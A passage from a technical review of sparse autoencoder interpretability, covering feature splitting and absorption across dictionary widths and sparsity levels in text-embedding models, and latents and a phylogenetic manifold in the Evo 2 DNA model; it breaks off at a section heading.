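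For proteins, the InterPro database can supply the parent-child pairs as well as the check. A researcher could take the best latents for each parent and child entry and calculate activation implication for all of those pairs, including any in which the parent latent is never active with the child latent. The calculation should count activity per domain, since the two latents may respond to different parts of the same domain.

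## Species names in text embeddings: do lost parent concepts come back?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a parent concept's latent disappears at intermediate SAE widths but returns once the dictionary is wide enough, provided that enough latents can be active at a time. Designs with a built-in hierarchy are instead based on the view that an ordinary SAE loses parent concepts and that extra width makes the loss worse. Peng et al. tested their account on the spelling of words, the locations of cities and the taxonomy of living things.

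Peng and colleagues used text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 produces vectors of 3,072 numbers, and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B produces vectors of 4,096. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts.

### The recovery principle

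The theory assumes that every vector is a sum of concept directions from one fixed list. If the list has $M$ concepts, the vector for text $x$ is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $z_i(x)$ is its strength in the text, which is zero for all but $K$ of the concepts. The question is what an SAE learns when its width $m$ is smaller than $M$.

Let $p_i$ be the share of texts that contain concept $i$, and number the concepts from the most common to the rarest. According to the recovery principle, the dictionary has a latent for concept $i$ whenever

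$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

$T(m)$ is the total frequency of the concepts that don't fit in the dictionary, meaning all but the $m$ most common. A concept gets its own latent if it is common enough compared with this total. The constant $C$ depends on how close a match is required, but not on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks, so rarer concepts also get latents while the common ones keep theirs.

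The proof compares texts that share one concept. Suppose the SAE accurately reconstructs texts about small red birds and texts about large blue birds. The latents it uses for the first must cover the directions for "small", "red" and "bird", and the latents it uses for the second must cover "large", "blue" and "bird". The two sets of directions share only "bird", so the latents used for both kinds of text must cover "bird" alone. The proof requires that concept strengths vary enough for the texts to fill the whole space spanned by the concepts' directions, that any two concepts sometimes occur apart, and that the SAE can use $K$ latents per text.

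The guarantee covers few concepts. If a concept's frequency falls with the square of its rank, $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the number of guaranteed concepts grows with $\sqrt{m}$. Even with $C = 1$, the guarantee would cover only about 22 concepts for 512 latents and 362 for 131,072. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that success on synthetic data depends on the assumptions behind the data and does not establish the same result for real language.

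Nested concepts break the condition that any two concepts sometimes occur apart, because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. The dictionary recovers all three if

$$p_i \ge C\,T\!\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{m}{3} \right\rfloor\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of the parent and $T$ is the sum of the frequencies of the families left out. The width is divided by three because a complete family needs three latents. The theorem guarantees latents that are active on nearly the same texts as the parent and each child, but it does not guarantee that their decoder directions match the true ones.

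### One, two or three latents for a family

Peng and colleagues use a parent concept, "pet", and two children, "cat" and "dog", to explain why a parent would disappear and then return. They ask what the best dictionary looks like when it has one, two or three latents for these concepts.

With a single latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog". It is active on every text about a pet, so it detects the parent concept. With two latents, one combines "pet" with "cat" and the other combines "pet" with "dog". These merged latents reconstruct the texts better, but neither is active on every text about a pet. With three latents, "pet", "cat" and "dog" can each have their own, so one latent again detects the parent concept.

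In the paper's worked example, parent and child always have equal strength. The table adds a case where the two strengths vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The last two columns give the share of the average squared length that the best dictionary of each kind fails to reconstruct.

| Latents for the family | Active per text | Latent for the whole family? | Error, equal strengths | Error, independent strengths |
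|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed latent | 1 | Yes | 25% | 33% |
| Two merged latents | 1 | No | 0% | 12.5% |
| Parent and two children | 2 | Yes | 0% | 0% |

When the parent and child have equal strengths, the two merged latents already reconstruct every text exactly, as in the three-subfamily example. The paper's example therefore describes a possible dictionary with three latents for the family but does not explain why training would produce it. The parent's return depends on the strengths varying independently, because a merged latent then cannot match both strengths, and a separate parent latent removes the remaining 12.5%.

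### Scores from kingdom to genus

To test the prediction on real models, Peng and colleagues chose three hierarchies with known labels. They kept only categories with at least 100 members.

| Hierarchy | Inputs | Levels (number of categories) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | The 200,000 most frequent English words | First letter (26), first two letters (216) |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | Continent (6), country (87) |
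| Taxonomy | 382,781 names of 123,495 species | Kingdom (4), phylum (12), class (33), order (131), family (276), genus (43) |

The species come from the backbone taxonomy of GBIF, an international database of biodiversity records. Each species in the test has a scientific name and at least one English common name. The number of categories drops sharply from family to genus because few genera have 100 species with English names, so the genus results come from unusually large genera.

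For each category, Peng and colleagues looked for the single best latent, as in k-sparse probing with $k = 1$. They tried every latent and every activation threshold on half of the data, kept the combination with the highest F1, and measured its F1 on the other half. For the taxonomy, they divided the species between the halves.

The average F1 for each level, pooled across the two embedding models, generally improves with dictionary width. It peaks at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies, including all six taxonomic ranks. If widening a dictionary simply replaced broad latents with narrow ones, the scores for kingdoms and phyla should have fallen as those for families and genera rose.

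Peng and colleagues also count a category as recovered if its F1 is above 0.6. The number of neighbouring levels recovered together, each by its own latent, grows with width too. But a latent with perfect precision needs a recall of only 0.43 to pass this cutoff. A latent for a class of animals could miss more than half of the class's members, including one or two whole orders, and the class would still count as recovered.

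The cutoff is also weak for the broadest ranks, because a latent active on every name would pass it for any kingdom that includes more than 43% of the names. For the taxonomy, the recall of each class latent on each order in its class would be more informative, since it would show any gaps directly.

Peng and colleagues also searched the widest Gemini dictionary for parent-child pairs without using labels and found 114,762, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A pair qualified only if the broader latent was active on at least about 70% of the narrower one's texts. Many narrow latents therefore have a parent that is usually active alongside them, but the search excluded the pairs whose parent is most often missing.

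The geography test shows that a parent concept can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues embedded city names alone, no SAE of any width reliably detected the continent, so they had to embed a question asking what continent the city is in. The embedding model may represent the continent only weakly when given a bare name, and a wider dictionary can't recover a concept that the embedding barely represents.

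### The letter "a" disappears and returns

Averages can hide a parent concept that is lost and then regained, so Peng and colleagues followed individual letters. In the Gemini dictionaries, the F1 for words starting with "a" falls and then rises as width increases. They found the same U-shaped curve for some other letters.

The table shows which "a" words the latents detect at three widths. Each recall figure is the share of held-out words with that prefix that activate the latent.

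| Width (active latents per text) | Latent | Main content of its direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 108 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 (32) | 1457 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 (32) | 1794 | "ab" and some "a" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 (32) | 413 | "ap" and some "a" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 (32) | 183 | "as" and some "a" | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
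| 131,072 (128) | 38618 | "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Over these four groups of words, the recall of the "a" latent falls from 96% to 37%, then returns to 96%. In the widest dictionary, the four two-letter prefixes have separate latents with recalls between 75% and 87%, so the parent and child latents coexist.

Peng and colleagues call the middle stage feature splitting, but latent 1457 has the pattern of absorption. It still exists but has large gaps, and the latents that fill those gaps contain part of its direction. For example, the direction of latent 1794 is about 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. The "ab" and "a" directions come from the widest dictionary, which Peng and colleagues use as a stand-in for the true concepts.

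The gaps also limit what one can conclude from their finding that latents persist as width grows. About 70% of the decoder directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents have a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every wider dictionary. But latent 1457 misses most of the words in the table even though its component along the final "a" direction is 0.92, above that threshold. So a close match in direction doesn't guarantee that a latent still covers the same words. Matching latents by their activations instead of their directions gives 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

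### What brings the parent back

In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues changed the number of active latents along with the width. Each text activates 32 latents in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 in those of up to 32,768, and 128 in the two widest. The "a" latent disappears between widths 512 and 2,048, while the number of active latents stays at 32, as one would expect if extra width makes absorption worse. It returns at 131,072, where four times as many latents are active, so width alone may not be responsible for its return.

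A control experiment suggests that sparsity matters more than dictionary width. When Peng and colleagues retrained smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents, the same as the widest ones, the dip in the U-shaped curve disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. A parent therefore need not be lost at middling widths, and a researcher could keep it by raising L0 instead of training a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

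None of the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had fewer than 128 active, so nobody knows whether the "a" latent would return in a very wide dictionary with only 32 active. If it did, width would be enough to bring parent concepts back. If it did not, the recovery would depend on L0 having risen as well.

The decoder directions don't settle the question either. Peng and colleagues compared the best latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes in two Gemini dictionaries. The median cosine similarity was 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072. Each median covers 231 pairs, of which 210 are between siblings and 21 are between a two-letter prefix and its parent, "a".

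Under the earlier formula for merged latents, $1/(1+b^2)$, a similarity of 0.144 means that the child component is about 2.4 times as long as the parent component, which is close to the ratios of 2.2 to 2.5 in the merged latents at a width of 2,048. The drop to almost zero is expected if the siblings no longer contain the parent. But the wider dictionary also had 128 active latents instead of 64 and trained for twice as many steps, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width.

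Increasing the number of active latents can keep one parent concept intact but make other latents less stable. With 128 latents active in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096, the share of directions that persist at every larger width fell from 73% to 59%.

### When a child is never much stronger than its parent

The claim that a wide enough dictionary recovers parents relies on an argument about how else it could divide up a family. If $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the strengths of a parent and child, and $a_p$ and $a_c$ their directions, then for any number $\lambda$

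$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

The right-hand side describes a dictionary that reconstructs the text equally well with the same number of latents. If $\lambda$ is positive, the parent's latent becomes stronger when the child is present, and the child's direction contains a negative amount of the parent. Both latents are still active on exactly the right texts, which is why the theorem guarantees when each latent is active but not that its direction is correct.

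A negative $\lambda$ gives absorption. If $\lambda = -\delta$, the parent's activation is $z_p - \delta z_c$ and the child's direction is $a_c + \delta a_p$, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof. Peng and colleagues rule out a negative $\lambda$ because they let a child be stronger than its parent. If the parent has strength 0.2 and the child 0.8, complete absorption ($\delta = 1$) would require the parent's latent to have activation −0.6. Activations can't be negative, so the latent stays at zero and the reconstruction contains too much of the parent.

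This protection disappears when the strengths are equal. The parent's activation is then $(1-\delta)z_p$, which is never negative, so absorption again adds no reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists constant strengths among the conditions of the original absorption proof. The two theorems have opposite conclusions because only one assumes constant strengths.

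Absorption can return even when the parent and child aren't exactly equal in strength. If the child is never more than twice as strong as the parent, then $z_p - 0.5\,z_c$ is never negative, and half-absorption incurs no penalty. Every degree of absorption is ruled out only if the model sometimes represents the child strongly and the parent very weakly. The hierarchical theorem assumes this by requiring every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 to occur with at least a minimum density.

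Even then, mild absorption costs very little. Suppose the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the child's latent keeps its activation of $z_c$. The parent's latent is then silent on a share $\delta/2$ of the texts, and the error is $\delta^3/8$ of the average squared length:

| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Texts on which the parent's latent is silent | Reconstruction error |
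|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 12.5% |

A parent's latent can thus miss a quarter of its cases with an error of 1.6%. For small $\delta$, absorption reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to $\delta$ but adds an error proportional to $\delta^3$, so some absorption lowers an L1 SAE's loss however weak the penalty is. Absorption has no such benefit in a TopK SAE with enough active latents. This is a good reason to expect Peng and colleagues' SAEs to give different results from L1 SAEs, whatever their widths.

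Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions, but not this assumption about strengths. It could easily fail for biological categories. If a model represents "beetle" and "insect" in nearly the same proportion for every beetle, one merged latent will be enough to represent both. A researcher could check this by training linear probes for a parent and its children and comparing the probes' outputs across many inputs.

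### Setting L0 too low

The result of the control experiment with 128 active latents is consistent with earlier work. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the correct L0 for an SAE is the average number of concepts the model represents per input, and that most commonly used SAEs have a lower L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed the effect on artificial data with five concepts, each present in 40% of the inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. One concept was positively correlated with the other four, which made it loosely like a parent. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE started with the correct directions but was limited to an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four concepts each took on part of the parent-like concept. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of it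 instead.

A larger example had 50 concepts and a correct L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. A researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction at a fixed L0 would therefore pick the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 5, mixing of concepts affected every latent. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed concepts but still learned many of them correctly.

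Raising L0 late in training did not fully repair a dictionary whose L0 had started too low. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 worked. If the same holds for biological models, it would be safer to approach the right L0 from above.

On real activations, the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix the same concepts point in similar directions. On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way gave the best sparse probing results. Peng and colleagues cite this work and suggest choosing the number of active latents from the similarity between directions.

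### Does more width help or hurt?

The finding that absorption grows with width now looks less like a contradiction. Chanin and colleagues varied width and L0 separately, whereas Peng and colleagues gave wider dictionaries more active latents. Both results would follow if extra width makes merging possible and a tight limit on active latents favors it.

This explanation is incomplete. In the first-letter experiment, raising L0 made latents activate on more of the right words but also on more of the wrong ones, whereas Peng and colleagues report a clear recovery for "a", where the dictionary had 128 latents for a single word. A TopK SAE gives a word or a species name as many active latents as a long paragraph, so their test inputs may have had unusually many latents for their content. The models also differ. Chanin and colleagues studied activations inside a language model, which Peng and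 colleagues name as the natural next test of their theory.

Some researchers doubt that scaling leads to a final list of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents between SAEs of different widths and trained further SAEs on the decoder directions. They concluded that SAEs do not find a complete and unique set of basic units. Peng and colleagues could answer that latents that break down further are merged latents, from dictionaries with too few latents or too low an L0. This answer is hard to refute because they could blame any latent that breaks down on a dictionary that was still too small.

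*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) takes a stronger position, that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies". It agrees with Peng and colleagues that splitting is poor evidence against a hierarchy in the model, but disagrees with them about whether an ordinary SAE can recover that hierarchy. The "a" latent in the widest Gemini dictionary is a counterexample to the claim that an ordinary SAE never can, though one letter is weak grounds for expecting lost superfamilies to return.

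### What a species name gives away

The taxonomy results concern text embeddings of species names, not the activations of protein or genome models. A text-embedding model can learn from written descriptions that a plant is a legume, whereas a genome model has to infer relationships from DNA alone.

The scientific name of every species begins with its genus, so a latent that detects only spelling can do well at that rank. Peng and colleagues found a latent for *Astragalus*, a large genus of legumes known as milkvetches, in both the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.87. Among the published examples, the Gemini latent is most active on "Astragal", the name of an architectural moulding, and responds to "Astragalomancy", a kind of fortune-telling. It also responds to a passage about locoweed, a common name for some of these plants, so it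 doesn't detect only spelling.

Common names make up about two thirds of the names in the test, and many contain a word such as "beetle" or "orchid" that identifies a broader group. Higher ranks are harder to infer from a scientific name, so scores for those ranks are better evidence of taxonomic information in the embedding model. But that information is still about how people classify organisms, so high scores for kingdoms and phyla cannot show that a model trained on sequences has a direction for either.

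The study's controls are the parts that carry over most directly to biological models. A researcher could train dictionaries on a protein model at several widths, repeat each width at several values of L0, and measure the recall of the best superfamily latent on every family. The grid should include wide dictionaries with a low L0, which Peng and colleagues did not test. If a superfamily latent returned only at a higher L0, that would suggest that the limit on active latents caused its gaps.

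## Evo 2: lineages as separate latents or as points on a curved surface

Evo 2 is a DNA model that predicts the next nucleotide in a sequence from up to a million earlier ones. Unlike a text-embedding model, it has to learn how species are related mostly from the sequences themselves. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained the larger of its two versions on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and viruses that infect bacteria. The preprint appeared in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026, as AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026) reported.

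In the second phase of Evo 2's training, Brixi and colleagues inserted tags with the full lineage, from domain to species, into the bacterial and archaeal genomes every 131,000 nucleotides. They did not train the model to predict the tags, but it could use them to predict the DNA that followed. If Evo 2 represents bacterial groups, the tags may be part of the reason.

### The dictionary for layer 26

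Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the published SAE with the Arc Institute, the nonprofit that leads the Evo project. It is a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of the smaller Evo 2, which has seven billion parameters and 32 layers. It has 32,768 latents for the layer's 4,096 dimensions, and an average of 64 are active on each nucleotide. The researchers chose layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on an initial inspection, according to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*.

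The training data were a billion activations, half from eukaryotes and half from prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea). Goodfire chose this mix to find both latents specific to one group and latents that generalise across the two.

Brixi and colleagues matched latents with concepts by looking for latents that were more active on sequences containing a concept than on sequences without it. The table lists some of the latents they found.

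| Latent | What it responds to | DNA used to find it | Other DNA on which they report activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19746 | Prophages, viral DNA inserted into a host genome | Phage regions in 100 prokaryotic genomes | Stored viral fragments in *E. coli* |
| 15680 | Protein-coding sequence | Human chromosome 1 | *E. coli* genes, a woolly mammoth gene |
| 28339 | Introns, the stretches that cells cut out of a gene's RNA | Human chromosome 1 | A woolly mammoth gene |
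| 28741 | Stretches that code for protein helices | *E. coli* genes | None |

For coding sequences and introns, they ranked latents by a weighted sum of activations. If $f_i$ is a latent's activation on nucleotide $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the annotated region and 0 outside, the score is

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

Activity outside the region (a false positive) counts against the latent three times as much as activity inside counts in its favour. The search used only human DNA, so a latent for coding sequences would not score lower for responding only to those of primates.

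Latent 15680 is clearly broader than that, since it is also active on *E. coli* genes. Brixi and colleagues suggest that it reflects a universal representation of coding sequence. It could still fail to activate on coding sequence in other lineages, such as plants or archaea, for which they report no scores.

None of the latents described in the Evo 2 paper represents a named clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. The paper's only comparison of lineages covers all 32,768 latents, measuring the share of nucleotides on which each is active in the *E. coli* genome and in an equally long stretch of human chromosome 17. Coding sequence fills most of a bacterial genome but only a small part of a human one, so a large difference between the two shares could come from a latent for coding sequence rather than one for bacteria.

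### A prophage latent that varies between genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the prophage latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, the latent was active cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy throughout or active in unrelated regions. Its predictions had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, compared with 0.680 for a classifier the researchers had trained on labelled Evo 2 activations.

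Absorption could produce this pattern. If the dictionary had a separate latent for the prophages of one group of hosts, the general latent could fail to activate on them. But Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the failures follow lineage, and Evo 2 may simply represent some prophages less clearly than others. A researcher could look for other latents that activate on the missed prophages, then check whether those latents are limited to related hosts.

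Overlap with annotations is indirect evidence. The review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) notes that the latents of biological models often capture fragmented or merged signals, and recommends altering the input as a more direct test. Brixi and colleagues did this for the prophage latent. Bacteria store fragments of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in their own genomes. The latent stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, but its pattern disappeared when they replaced the repeats with varied scrambled sequences. The latent therefore seems to respond to the arrangement that marks viral DNA rather than to particular viruses that Evo 2 memorised.

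### One average vector for each species

Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) looks for lineages in the model's activations, without an SAE. It uses more than 2,400 bacterial species from the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB), which includes a tree based on 120 genes that nearly all bacteria have. The length of each branch reflects how many mutations accumulated along it, and the phylogenetic distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them.

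The researchers had to avoid a simple confounder. If they gave Evo 2 the same gene from two related species, the two sequences would be nearly identical, so the activations would be too, whether or not the model represents ancestry. They therefore built each species' vector from random parts of its genome:

1. They drew random regions of 4,000 nucleotides, covering about 5% of the genome.
2. They recorded the activations in layer 24, where probes for taxonomic groups had worked best.
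3. They kept only the last 2,000 nucleotides of each region, so that the model had enough context to pick up signs of the species.
4. They averaged these activations over all regions.

For a genome the size of *E. coli*'s, this means averaging over about 116,000 nucleotides, so whatever is specific to one gene should largely cancel out.

### Distance along the surface

Cosine similarity between these vectors mostly fell as phylogenetic distance rose, but not in a straight line. Goodfire therefore also measured distance along the surface on which the species seem to lie. The researchers connected each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that linked all of them into one network. They measured each link by the angle between the two vectors and, for any pair of species, found the shortest path through the network:

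$$D(u,v) = \min_{\text{paths}} \sum_t \arccos\frac{w_t \cdot w_{t+1}}{\lVert w_t \rVert\,\lVert w_{t+1} \rVert}$$

Here $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are consecutive species on a path from $u$ to $v$.

Distance along a path through neighboring species can differ from direct distance. Suppose five species lie along $e_1$, $e_1 + e_2$, $e_2$, $e_2 + e_3$ and $e_3$, where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are perpendicular directions. Each species is 45° from the next. Measured directly, the third and fifth species are both 90° from the first. Measured along the path, they are 90° and 180° away, so only the path distance shows that the fifth is farther from the first.

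On the real data, path length rose roughly in line with phylogenetic distance, except at the largest distances, which almost always involved the order Mycoplasmatales. These bacteria have no cell walls and very small genomes, and they use stop codons, the signals that end a protein, in an unusual way.

### A flat map with ripples

A curved surface can have a simpler underlying structure. Goodfire gives the example of a language model's representation of cities, which contains a flat map of latitude and longitude along with other information about each city. The researchers looked for a similar map of species by training a linear projection so that cosine similarity within a smaller subspace would match phylogenetic distance.

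Ten dimensions were enough for a correlation of 0.98 on the training species and captured about 70% of the variance in the species vectors. Goodfire interprets the remaining variance as curvature, or "ripples", on top of the flat map. The ripples may carry biological information about particular groups, or they may only help the model distinguish similar species.

In a harder test, the researchers left about 20 whole clades, together a fifth of the species, out of training in each run and then predicted the distances for them. The correlation was about 0.9, compared with close to 0.98 when the test species came from clades in the training data, so most of the map extends to clades it was not trained on. Goodfire suggests that each clade may have an extra direction of its own, which the projection cannot be trained to ignore without data from that clade.

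These correlations cover all pairs of species, and most pairs are only distantly related. A map could therefore score well overall while placing close relatives in the wrong order. Separate correlations within each phylum, class and family would show how far down the tree the map remains accurate.

### A reproduction with weaker correlations

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the analysis in four and a half days on a single graphics processor. It used 2,458 species, the same layer and the same number of neighbours. The results point in the same direction but are much weaker:

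| Measure compared with phylogenetic distance | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Path length through the network | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Distance in the ten-dimensional subspace | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The original post shows the first two correlations only in charts, so the values given here come from the reproduction. The write-up suggests that its species, drawn from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, may have covered the tree unevenly. It also proposes that the third row compares a score on training species with one on held-out clades, but that can't explain the gap, because Goodfire's 0.98 is also a training score and the held-out score of 0.9 is still far above 0.50.

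Sampling may be a better explanation. The write-up mentions both 5% coverage and five samples per genome. If the reproduction used only five regions of 4,000 nucleotides per genome, they would cover about 0.4% of a genome like *E. coli*'s, and the averages would be much noisier than in the original. So the reproduction is independent evidence that Evo 2's activations reflect relatedness to some degree, but it doesn't confirm how closely.

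### Ancestry or base composition

Even a strong correlation would not show that Evo 2 represents a family tree. Related bacteria tend to have similar statistics throughout their genomes, including the proportion of the letters G and C, the choice among codons (triplets of letters) that specify the same amino acid, and the frequencies of short letter combinations. Sampling random regions prevents a comparison of matching genes but leaves these statistics intact. A model that tracks them to predict the next letter would place relatives close together without encoding which lineages branched off from which.

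Goodfire's results support this explanation. The main axis of the ten-dimensional subspace correlates with the frequencies of certain codons. A model built from decision trees also predicted a species' position in the subspace from the frequencies of DNA sequences up to four letters long, with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire describes species as genomic "styles", which Evo 2 infers from the sequence much as a language model might infer an author from word choice. The outlying Mycoplasmatales fit this view, since their DNA is unusual in ways that affect prediction.

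A useful control would be to run the same analysis on the frequencies of the 340 possible DNA sequences of one to four letters, instead of on Evo 2's activations. If the frequencies gave a similar correlation on held-out clades, the activations would add little. It would also help to build a tree from the species vectors and compare its branching order with GTDB's, because distances alone are a crude summary of a tree. Repeating the work on the version of Evo 2 from before the second training phase would show how much the lineage tags contributed.

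Whether a latent tracks ancestry or composition affects how a researcher should label it. A researcher could easily mislabel a latent for DNA rich in G and C as a latent for *Streptomyces*, because that genus has such DNA. In both cases, the dictionary has the same problem of representing gradual variation with separate latents, since composition and relatedness both vary by degrees.

### Separate clade directions can produce the same distances

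Goodfire's correlations also fit a model that has no continuous surface. Suppose Evo 2 had a separate direction $e_j$ for every clade, all perpendicular and of length one. If $\ell_j$ is the length of the branch leading to clade $j$, let the vector for a species be

$$x = \sum_{j} \sqrt{\ell_j}\; e_j$$

summed over all the clades it belongs to. Two species share the terms for their common clades, which cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms belong to the branches that connect the two species, so

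$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \text{phylogenetic distance between } x \text{ and } y$$

The match is exact even though this model is fully nested. Every clade has a direction common to all its members, and an SAE could split or absorb any of these directions. If all species are equally far from the root, cosine similarity also falls steadily with phylogenetic distance, as Goodfire observed in Evo 2.

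The small number of dimensions is better evidence for a continuous map. A two-way branching tree of 2,400 species has about 4,800 branches, yet ten dimensions were enough to give a correlation of 0.98. Still, a few deep branches account for much of the distance between most pairs of species, so directions for smaller clades could exist outside those ten dimensions. This would fit Goodfire's suggestion of an extra direction for each clade. Evo 2 may well combine a continuous map of broad relationships with separate directions for some groups.

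### How latents cover a continuous surface

To the extent that the model represents relatedness as continuous, a group can appear spread over many latents for a third reason, besides its concept being split or distributed. Its members are close to each other on the surface, but the model has no boundary separating them from other lineages.

For example, suppose the model places species on a half circle, at angles $\theta$ from 0° to 180°, with relatives next to each other, and represents each one as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If only one latent can be active on each species, an SAE reconstructs them best by spacing its latents evenly and giving each a stretch of the arc. The table shows the share of the squared length that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

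| Latents on the half circle | Stretch covered by each | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180° | 50% |
| 3 | 60° | 8.7% |
| 6 | 30° | 2.3% |
| 12 | 15° | 0.6% |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. A family of nested concepts has no more directions to find once every parent and child has a latent, but an arc can always be divided further, so the model contains no correct set of latents for an SAE of any width to recover.

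Suppose a clade occupies the arc from 0° to 60°. With three latents, one covers the arc exactly. With six, two latents each cover half of it, so the best single latent has an F1 of 0.67 and the two together reach 1. A k-sparse probe would find the same pattern for a split concept. Each narrower latent also has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the broad one, so it could easily be mistaken for a latent that has absorbed the broad one's direction. But no concept has been lost, because the model never had a separate concept for "0° to 60°".

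A linear probe can misleadingly suggest that it was. With a suitable threshold, a probe pointing at 30° identifies the clade perfectly, but a probe pointing at 40° identifies the species between 10° and 70° just as well, even though they don't form a clade. In this model, a latent can also cover part of one clade and part of its neighbour, which would be odd for a latent that had split off from a parent.

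### Tiling, capture and dilution

Latents can also represent an arc without dividing it into patches. If two latents can be active at once, three latents pointing at 0°, 90° and 180° reconstruct the whole half circle exactly. The latents serve as axes, and how strongly each is active encodes a species' position.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use "capture" for the solution with axes and "tiling" for the one with patches. An SAE captures a surface if a small, fixed group $S$ of latents can reconstruct every point on it:

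$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on the surface}$$

They used artificial data to test when this happens, mixing several known surfaces in 128 dimensions and using an SAE with 512 latents. Capture worked best with about four latents active. With fewer, the SAE shattered each surface across unrelated groups of latents. With more, many redundant latents were active on each point and individual latents became less specific, which they call dilution.

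They report that trained SAEs usually end up with a mixture of patches and axes. Some parts of a surface have finer patches than necessary, while several latents cover other parts redundantly. They examined concepts such as ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Species are more complicated than any of these, so the result is a plausible guide to Evo 2 but not direct evidence about it.

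Different patches can cover the same surface equally well, so SAEs trained from different starting points may learn different latents without either being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents, using a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend not to be. On the artificial data, this model recovered the groups belonging to each surface, while similarity between decoder directions was not enough on its own to identify them.

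No published work has compared the Evo 2 dictionary with the phylogeny surface. Goodfire considers SAEs poorly suited to such surfaces, but its post does not test this. An average of 64 latents are active on each nucleotide to represent everything the model encodes there, and capturing a ten-dimensional map would require about ten of them. The SAE also works on single nucleotides, whereas the surface appears in averages over whole genomes. If lineage contributes only a small part of each activation, the SAE may leave much of it in the reconstruction error.

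*Sparse Autoencoders for Evo 2* made its weights public, so a researcher could average each latent's activation over the genome of each of the same 2,400 species. If a latent represents a clade, its average should be similar throughout the clade and drop sharply at the edge, whereas the average for a latent that represents a patch of the surface should fade gradually from one clade into the next. The researcher should first check that the surface is still present at layer 26, where the SAE was trained, because it was found at layer 24.

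### The species in the training data

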